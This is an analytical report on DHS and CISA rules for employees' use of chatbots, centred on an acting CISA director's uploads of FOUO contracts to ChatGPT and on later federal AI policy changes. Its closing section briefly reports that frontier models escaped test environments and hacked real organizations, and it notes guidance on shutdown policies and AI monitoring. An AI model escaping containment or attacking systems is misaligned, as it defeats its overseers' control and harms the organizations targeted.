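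## What DHS allowed its staff to do with AI chatbots

No published DHS rule since 2023 would have let an employee put a contract marked "for official use only" into public ChatGPT. Until May 2025, trained staff could use the chatbot with public information. After that, they needed an exception to use it at all, and DHS directed them to its own tools. Neither CISA nor DHS has published the terms of Gottumukkala's exception, so it isn't clear how far it departed from these rules.

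### Public information only

Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief information officer, set the first rule in a memo dated October 24, 2023. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*, he wrote that DHS "must enable and encourage" responsible use of commercial generative AI, and promised a list of conditionally approved tools "for use on open-source information only", meaning publicly available information. The first approved tools included ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Hysen suggested using such tools for first drafts, research on public information and meeting preparation.

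MeriTalk reported that DHS reviewed each tool's likely uses, privacy and legal problems, security and terms of service before approving it. To use an approved tool, an employee needed training in responsible AI use and a supervisor's approval. In a November privacy assessment of the approved tools, DHS (2023) said it had "partially mitigated" the risk that staff would mishandle personal information in a chatbot's answers, mainly through training and rules of behavior.

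These safeguards relied heavily on employees following instructions. Hysen told FedScoop in *Homeland Security employees expressing ‘good interest’ in using public generative AI tools* that DHS was not specifically tracking how much employees used each tool. The department's inspector general later criticized its oversight of the approved tools as insufficient, according to Biometric Update. An employee could easily misjudge whether a document was public, and DHS might not have noticed.

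According to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), staff could use commercial AI tools in their daily work to produce content such as text, images and computer code. CISA wrote in December 2024 that it also allowed such tools, "in accordance with DHS policy". If Gottumukkala had arrived six months earlier, he could have used ChatGPT on the same terms as any other trained employee, but not for contracts marked "for official use only" (FOUO).

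### What DHSChat could accept

When Boyce announced DHSChat in December 2024, he said its uses included summarizing complex documents and reports, but he did not list the kinds of sensitive information it could accept.

The U.S. Coast Guard's June 2025 *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists the kinds of information members could enter. Besides FOUO material, they could enter personal information, law enforcement sensitive material, sensitive security information and controlled unclassified information with "no special designations". Members could also use the Army's CamoGPT and the Air Force's NIPRGPT. Of these categories, the guide lists only FOUO and controlled unclassified information for those two tools.

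Even DHSChat had limits on what staff could enter. The guide refers users to each tool's rules of behavior for the types of data prohibited in that tool. The words "no special designations" probably exclude documents with stricter handling rules, which might include some files from a contract competition, such as rival bids. A user could share a DHSChat workspace with up to 10 colleagues, but the FOUO directive would still require each of them to have a need-to-know.

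The guide is for the Coast Guard. CISA staff probably had similar permissions because DHSChat is a department-wide system, but CISA could have set stricter rules.

### The May 2025 ban

In May 2025, DHS chief information officer Antoine McCord revoked the approvals of commercial tools and told staff to use internal ones. His memo defined a commercial tool as a generative AI product available to the general public for use or purchase, so the ban also covered paid ChatGPT accounts. Murray wrote that the Coast Guard told its members to cancel any subscriptions.

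The reason for the ban is less certain. Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* reported, citing two anonymous sources, that officials "abruptly shut down" access after suspicions that workers had used commercial tools improperly with sensitive data. DHS did not answer questions about this. Reuters did not report how many workers were under suspicion or what kind of data they had entered.

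The same two people told Reuters that staff from DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, had told DHS officials to use Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company. DHS had not approved Grok, and a spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular product. Banning every commercial chatbot would have made such a push harder, so preventing it could have been another motive for the ban. But Reuters quoted nobody who gave that as the reason, and it could not determine whether the ban had stopped DOGE from promoting Grok.

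If the two sources are right about the sensitive data, DHS had recently dealt with the same kind of lapse that CISA's sensors flagged in August. Some CISA employees nevertheless received exceptions to the ban. Three officials told Politico that DHS was already blocking ChatGPT when Gottumukkala asked for access. If so, his uploads can't have prompted the ban.

### One FOUO contract under each rule

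Suppose a CISA employee with a need-to-know wants a one-page summary of a contract marked FOUO.

| Rule | Public ChatGPT | DHSChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 memo, until May 2025 | Open to trained staff with a supervisor's approval, but not for this contract | Launched in December 2024 for nonpublic data; an option for staff with access |
| May 2025 ban | Not allowed for work | The approved route for staff with access |
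| Temporary exception | Allowed, but there is no public evidence that the exception covered FOUO files | Still the approved route |

Under the 2023 rule, the employee could have asked ChatGPT for a template or for an explanation of a standard clause from the published federal contracting rules, and then written the summary without the chatbot's help. Deleting the FOUO heading would not have made the contract public information. After May 2025, even asking ChatGPT for the template would have broken the rules.

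It is less clear what the exception allowed. If it only restored the 2023 rule for a few people, it still did not permit uploading the contract. If it also allowed nonpublic material, whoever approved it had to reconcile that with the FOUO directive's requirement for government-certified systems.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made ChatGPT available across all its divisions, but its guidelines prohibit staff from entering "procurement-sensitive information", controlled unclassified information or internal deliberations. A contract marked "for official use only" would probably be off limits at HHS too.

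### Whether CISA staff had DHSChat

CISA staff probably had some access to DHSChat by July 2025, but no public document confirms it. Although Boyce did not name the ten operating agencies in the 2024 pilot, DHS doesn't have many more than ten, so CISA was likely one of them. The pilot may have reached only a few people there.

McCord's instruction to use internal tools also suggests that most of the department had them, since it would have made little sense otherwise. Still, access could lag behind the rules, as it apparently did in the Coast Guard.

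CISA also had its own chatbot, CISAChat. According to the agency's December 2024 inventory, authorized staff could use it to search and summarize "agency-created materials and internal content", which would seem to include a contracting document written at CISA. But CISAChat was then in the "implementation and assessment" stage, and Gottumukkala may not have had access to it by the following summer. The inventory didn't mention DHSChat, which DHS announced a day later.

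So Gottumukkala may have had two internal alternatives, or none that worked for him. If he had none, his request for ChatGPT would be more understandable, but the FOUO rules would still have been the same. He could also have asked one of his staff to summarize the contracts.

### The exception as a control

When an agency blocks ChatGPT, employees on its network can't reach the site to upload anything. An exception lifts the block for particular people, and the agency then has to rely on whatever conditions and monitoring it has put in place instead.

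It isn't public whether CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer, which received Gottumukkala's request, could exempt someone from a department-wide ban on its own or needed approval from McCord's office at DHS. If McCord's office approved the exception, McCord was reviewing the results of his own office's decision when he reportedly took part in the inquiry into the uploads.

The Pentagon has set much stricter terms for another kind of AI exception. In a memo reported by CBS News, it ordered commanders to remove the AI company Anthropic's products from key national security systems. The official who wrote the memo said that only she could grant exceptions, and that she would consider them only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative" and if the office submitted a plan for reducing the risk. The systems included those for nuclear weapons and missile defense, so a request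 to use an office chatbot would not need the same scrutiny. But it would have been useful for CISA to ask Gottumukkala what ChatGPT would do for him that an internal tool could not.

CISA could also have limited the exception to public information, required an account with model training switched off, or approved it for one task. It called the exception temporary, so it presumably had an end date. An end date limits how long a user has to make a mistake, but doesn't prevent mistakes while the exception is in force.

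Monitoring is the other safeguard. CISA has not described the sensors that flagged the uploads, but software of this type, known as data loss prevention, generally works like this:

1. A program on the employee's computer or at the edge of the network inspects outgoing material. Traffic to ChatGPT is encrypted, so a program at the edge must decrypt it to read a file. Otherwise it sees little more than the destination and the size of the transfer.
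2. The program compares the material with a set of rules. It might look for the words "for official use only" or for the format of a contract number.
3. If it finds a match, it records the transfer, alerts security staff or blocks the file.

By December 2024, CISA had at least one cloud security tool that used machine learning to apply data loss prevention rules. That tool may or may not have produced the August alerts.

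Only blocking an upload keeps the file inside the agency. If the upload just triggers an alert, the file may already be on OpenAI's servers by the time anyone reads the alert. Security staff can then work out what the file contained, ask OpenAI to delete it and stop the employee from uploading more, but they can't be sure of undoing the exposure. Alerts are therefore more useful against a series of small leaks than against one very sensitive document. If CISA is right that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, the August alerts came too late to prevent any of his uploads.

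Because the bar for the FOUO label is low, software that blocked every marked file could interrupt legitimate exchanges with contractors. It might also miss a paragraph pasted without the heading or a scanned page it couldn't read.

### When the director asks for the exception

Robert Costello, who ran the office that received the request, worked under Gottumukkala. He could have refused, but Gottumukkala had influence over his career. The attempt to transfer Costello in January 2026 has no known connection to ChatGPT, but it shows why a subordinate might hesitate to refuse the acting director.

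One official complained that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand," which may mean only that staff felt they had no choice, even if he threatened no one.

Agency heads have to decide which security risks are worth taking, but Gottumukkala wanted this access for himself, and a mistake could expose information belonging to the whole department. The obvious solution was to send the request to DHS headquarters, where McCord did not report to him. CISA has not mentioned doing so. A written justification would also have helped, particularly if Gottumukkala had to meet the same conditions as the other employees with exceptions.

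### The case for allowing exceptions

A strict ban can lead employees to use tools the agency can't monitor. Bloomberg Law observed that officials still use public chatbots even though more employers now provide their own. Someone who can't open ChatGPT at work can photograph a page and upload it from a personal phone, where the agency's sensors can't detect it. When employees use an approved account on the agency's network, security staff at least have a chance of noticing a problem, as they apparently did in August.

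CISA also advises other organizations on security, and its staff will give better advice about chatbots if they have used the same ones as those organizations. In-house tools may lack features that commercial ones have. Some agencies also want employees to take more risks with AI. The Department of the Interior (2026) proposed exploring rewards for "responsible risk acceptance that accelerates progress" in its generative AI policy.

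These are good reasons to let some people use ChatGPT, but almost all of them apply to public information. CISA staff could test how well a chatbot summarizes contracts by giving it a published or invented contract. To justify uploading a real FOUO contract, CISA would have to show that the work was important and that no internal tool could do it.

### The rules in late 2026

DHS said in 2025 that it was writing a generative AI policy. No such policy appears to be public as of early December 2026, though the department may have issued one internally. Other departments have published theirs. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* is dated December 29, 2025, and Interior's policy followed in February 2026.

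In October 2026, DHS released a revision of its general directive on using and buying AI. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the revision took effect in September and was mostly in line with the 2025 version. The most disputed addition allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiration date.

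Bowman and the other critic Wilkinson quoted were worried mainly about surveillance, and neither mentioned Gottumukkala. But the provision also matters for exceptions, because a CISA director would need a waiver from an official at DHS headquarters and could not get one just by asking his own staff. A waiver could last indefinitely, unlike the temporary exception CISA described. But waiving the AI directive would not obviously lift a ban imposed by a separate memo.

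The ban on commercial chatbots may still be in force, since DHS does not appear to have announced an end to it. In January 2026, after Politico's article, CISA said its policy remained "to block access to ChatGPT by default unless granted an exception", according to The Mainstream's *US cyber agency probes AI use after official files uploaded*. The policy therefore still allowed exceptions at that point, despite the publicity.

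DHS agencies have also continued to build their own tools. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes STELLA, a platform that would give developers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement access to language models inside the agency's secure cloud, with logging and other safeguards. The project was public by January and still listed as not yet deployed in July.

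In October, DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese AI model DeepSeek immediately. The order cited data going to servers in China and possible malware (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). Those concerns have little to do with an American official's use of ChatGPT.

No public DHS document appears to link any change in the department's rules to Gottumukkala's uploads. CISA could have tightened its procedure for exceptions after the August 2025 alerts without announcing it.

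## Whether the episode changed federal rules on generative AI

Gottumukkala's uploads don't appear to have led to any federal rule on generative AI. Several rules changed in the nine months after Politico's article, but each change has an explanation that doesn't involve CISA. Some of the changes gave government staff more access to ChatGPT.

### Who sets the rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda on AI that executive agencies must follow. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, arranges discounts with AI companies and writes terms for AI contracts. In August 2025, the month of the CISA alerts, GSA also launched USAi, a platform meant to help agencies adopt general-purpose AI.

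An agency's chief information officer usually decides which chatbots staff can use. OMB requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, and one person can hold both jobs. Congress makes its own rules for its staff. In the Senate, the chief information officer of the Sergeant at Arms approves the tools.

Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, argued that OMB had given agencies more discretion under Trump than under Biden, so safeguards now depend more on each agency's staff and budget. Langevin counted DHS among the better-prepared departments, with central oversight of AI and detailed public inventories of its uses. A shortage of policy is therefore an unlikely cause of the uploads.

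### What OMB requires of agencies

OMB's main memo on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, dates from April 3, 2025, about six weeks before Gottumukkala joined CISA. It carries out Trump's order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, apparently the order McCarthy cited in CISA's defense. The White House (2025) announcement of the memo quoted Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing.

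OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) deals directly with staff use of chatbots in only one short paragraph. Under it, agencies "should" write a policy within 270 days on acceptable uses of generative AI, with safeguards and oversight, which is weaker than the "must" OMB used for appointing a chief AI officer. OMB left agencies to decide which tools to allow, what information staff could enter, who could grant exceptions and what would happen to violators.

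Agencies had 270 days, until December 29, 2025, to put a policy in place. That deadline fell after Gottumukkala used ChatGPT but before the public learned of the uploads.

Other parts of the memo also bear on the case:

- Existing federal rules on information stay in force, so the memo did not loosen the restrictions on FOUO documents.
- Contracts should stop vendors from using government data to train their commercial products without the agency's express permission. An employee who opens a consumer account gets the company's standard terms instead.
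- Federal staff have a responsibility to know the basics of using AI responsibly, and agencies should draw on the annual training that OMB and GSA provide.
- Agencies must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI use. This makes sense for routine requests, but less so when the request comes from the head of the agency.

OMB reserved its strictest safeguards, including testing, an impact assessment and independent review, for "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A chatbot's summary of a contract would rarely qualify. The definition depends on how an agency uses the output and does not address what users upload, which was the problem at CISA.

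A second memo, OMB's M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers buying language models and carries out Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Agencies must write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts. They also had to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

OMB memo M-26-04 requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy and resources for users, such as tutorials. These might help employees use a chatbot properly, but the memo sets no limits on what staff can enter. Because it applies to models that an agency procures, it probably doesn't cover employees' personal accounts.

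### Blocking public tools

The best argument for blocking public chatbots is that nobody can reliably take back a document once it is on a company's servers. Hansen reported that CISA blocked ChatGPT by default. Without his exception, the block should have stopped Gottumukkala from uploading anything over the agency's network.

DHS has since set a stricter procedure for exceptions to its ban on DeepSeek, which Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered on June 26, 2026, though public notice came only in October. According to Johnson, an agency seeking an exception must apply 60 days in advance and offer a "compelling justification", such as being unable to carry out a critical function otherwise.

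Under a similar procedure for ChatGPT, Gottumukkala could not have started before mid-July 2025, when CISA says he stopped, even if he had applied on the day he arrived. He would also have had to explain why an internal chatbot would not meet his needs. A 60-day wait would be excessive for most office software, but even a short delay and a written reason could have prompted someone to ask which documents he planned to upload.

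The main weakness of a block is that its protection depends on how well its exceptions are controlled. It also doesn't stop employees from using ChatGPT on a personal phone.

### Supplying versions under contract

An employer can instead give staff a chatbot under terms it has negotiated, so they have less reason to look for another. The Senate did this on March 9, 2026, when the Sergeant at Arms' chief information officer told aides they could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for official work. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* described the approval as a sign of how common chatbots had become in workplaces.

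Every Senate employee can have one free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise, and Copilot was already part of the Senate's Microsoft software. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the memo in full. The memo describes data protections only for Copilot, which keeps what staff share inside Microsoft's secure government environment.

If Gottumukkala had used a contracted version of ChatGPT, OpenAI would not have trained on his files by default. The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted consumer chats would not have covered those files either, at least if he had an Enterprise account. But a contract alone would not satisfy the FOUO rules, which also require government approval of the system.

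Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to federal agencies using generative AI. Several AI companies were offering them a year of access for $1 or less through GSA's OneGov program, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

The approach makes an agency dependent on its supplier, as the State Department found in early 2026. When the department replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, its internal chatbot had no information from after May 2024, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*. Employees have a new reason to use public chatbots when the official one is out of date.

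Senator Schatz's office published a letter about the administration's plans for a government AI platform, arguing that removing barriers to data-sharing could weaken protections "across agencies". A platform that holds material from many agencies would also be a more valuable target for hackers than one official's ChatGPT account.

### Allowing wide use with training and monitoring

Much office work involves nothing sensitive, so an agency can let staff use public chatbots, teach them what not to enter and watch for mistakes. The case for this approach is that training still applies when someone switches to a device the agency doesn't control, and that staff get current tools without waiting for a contract.

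DHS came close to this approach from 2023 until its May 2025 ban. The Senate also came close before the March approval, since its 2023 rule allowed ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing's chatbot only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. A September 2024 House policy bars staff from entering sensitive information into chatbots, but the House has not released the detailed guidance. These are imperfect examples because how closely either chamber monitors its staff isn't public.

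Such a policy would have prohibited the CISA uploads but not blocked them. Sensors might have raised an alert later, which is roughly what happened under CISA's exception. The policy's weakness is that one person's misjudgment can expose even a labeled document.

For contracts marked "for official use only," the best arrangement is probably to let staff use an internal or contracted chatbot and to block public chatbots. DHS had largely set this up by the summer of 2025, so a new rule would have added little. CISA had more to gain from reconsidering how it granted exceptions to the block.

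### What changed after January 2026

| Date | Change | Stated reason or origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Interior Department issues its generative AI policy | OMB had recommended such policies by December 29, 2025 |
| Around March 2026 | State, Treasury and Health and Human Services drop Claude | Trump ordered agencies to stop using it |
| March 9, 2026 | Senate approves three chatbots for official data | Framework adopted in October 2025 |
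| March 11, 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their rules on buying language models | OMB memo of December 2025 |
| June 26, 2026 | DHS orders DeepSeek's removal | Data stored in China and risks to federal systems |
| October 19, 2026 | GSA's contract clause on AI takes effect | Draft rule and two rounds of public comment |

Interior's policy was more likely a little late for OMB's 270-day deadline than a reaction to the uploads at CISA. Of the agency policies, it looks the most connected to the uploads, because it covers how staff use generative AI and appeared within weeks of Politico's article. But the Department of Energy's policy is dated December 29, the last day of OMB's period, so agencies were already working toward that date.

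The departments dropped Claude over the government's dispute with its developer, Anthropic, not over employees' handling of documents. Anthropic had refused to let the military use the model for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ended a $200 million contract, and Anthropic responded with two lawsuits.

Health and Human Services told its staff to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead. The Senate approved the same two products at about the same time, roughly six weeks after the uploads became public. If the episode had made officials wary of ChatGPT, their wariness would probably have shown by then. They may well have thought that a contracted version solved the problem, but the Senate memo does not mention CISA or Gottumukkala.

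Aubrey Wilson of the PopVox Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks Congress's use of AI, told FedScoop that these were the first tools approved for official Senate data under the October 2025 framework. That framework came after the uploads but three months before they became public. The Senate has not published the framework, so its origins are hard to check. Wilson complained that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or explains what approval requires.

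M-26-04 also continued to affect purchasing after its March deadline. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) cited it and Trump's order as the basis for a purchasing rule.

GSA's clause is more relevant to the uploads because it covers what AI companies can do with government information. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that it lets hosting, support and security firms access only what they need to perform the contract. It also defines "government usage context" as information generated by the government's use of AI that could reveal how the government works or what it is doing in private. A record of an official's questions about a contract would seem to fit this definition.

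Will noted that the definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at a GSA listening session in July. Will did not connect it to the CISA case. The clause applies only when the government is buying AI, so it would not have covered Gottumukkala if he had an ordinary consumer account.

Mullin's reasoning about DeepSeek overlaps with the CISA case too. He wrote that a chatbot's "prompt and response" process could transfer sensitive data to the Chinese government, and an American chatbot also sends what users type to an outside company. But the campaign against DeepSeek began before the uploads. In February 2025, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to ban it from government devices, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*.

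### Where the uploads had an effect

The timing of the changes above looks like coincidence. None has been attributed to the uploads in an official document or by anyone involved, which would be the best evidence of a link. Each also either has an obvious earlier cause or doesn't concern what staff enter into public chatbots.

The clearest direct effect on government was Grassley's February 5 letter, which requested records about one official's conduct. A full answer would not necessarily have led to a new policy. The publicity may also have contributed to Gottumukkala's removal, but that was a personnel decision.

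Outside government, people mainly used the episode as an example. Public Citizen cited it as a failure of procurement and governance, Bloomberg Law as a case of "shadow AI", and Freestone as a warning about approving a tool without controlling its uses. Such arguments can slowly influence policy, but no agency appears to have cited any of them when changing a rule.

No public bill appears to name the uploads. It is unclear whether an inspector general has examined them, since one could do so without announcing it. On April 13, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of federal AI purchasing that included DHS. The uploads did not prompt that review, because GAO began the audit in October 2024 and the contracts in its sample date from February 2025 or earlier.

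GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that DHS and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed to require this. That could help DHS write better contracts for tools like DHSChat, but an employee's misuse of a public chatbot would not obviously count as a lesson about purchasing.

The lack of new rules is not very surprising, because the FOUO directive already restricted where staff could send the documents and DHS had banned public chatbots for work. The administration also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, so it had little reason to respond with government-wide restrictions. Chief information officers may have reacted more quietly, by refusing exceptions or changing their monitoring software's settings. Such changes rarely become public, so there is much better evidence about published rules than about daily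 practice.

### The shift to AI agents

Federal attention had moved to AI agents by the autumn of 2026. On June 4, the House cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on advanced models, agents and AI coding tools (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations or websites.

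In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Days later, CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department center published voluntary guidance for AI companies. The agencies recommended stronger technical controls on tests, outside auditors and policies on when to shut a model down, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). They also warned companies not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

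Johnson's article on the guidance does not mention the uploads, even though CISA was advising AI companies on security nine months after the story about its own acting director. CISA's role in AI policy was uncertain for other reasons. Earlier that month, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency had no visible part in the task force.

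The uploads had not disappeared from the discussion entirely, since Freestone applied the episode to AI agents in September. But a rule about what staff may enter into AI tools would do little to stop a program that acts without being told to. Monitoring outgoing traffic helps in both cases, but an alert that arrives weeks later would be even less useful for agents, because a program can do much more in that time than one person uploading contracts.
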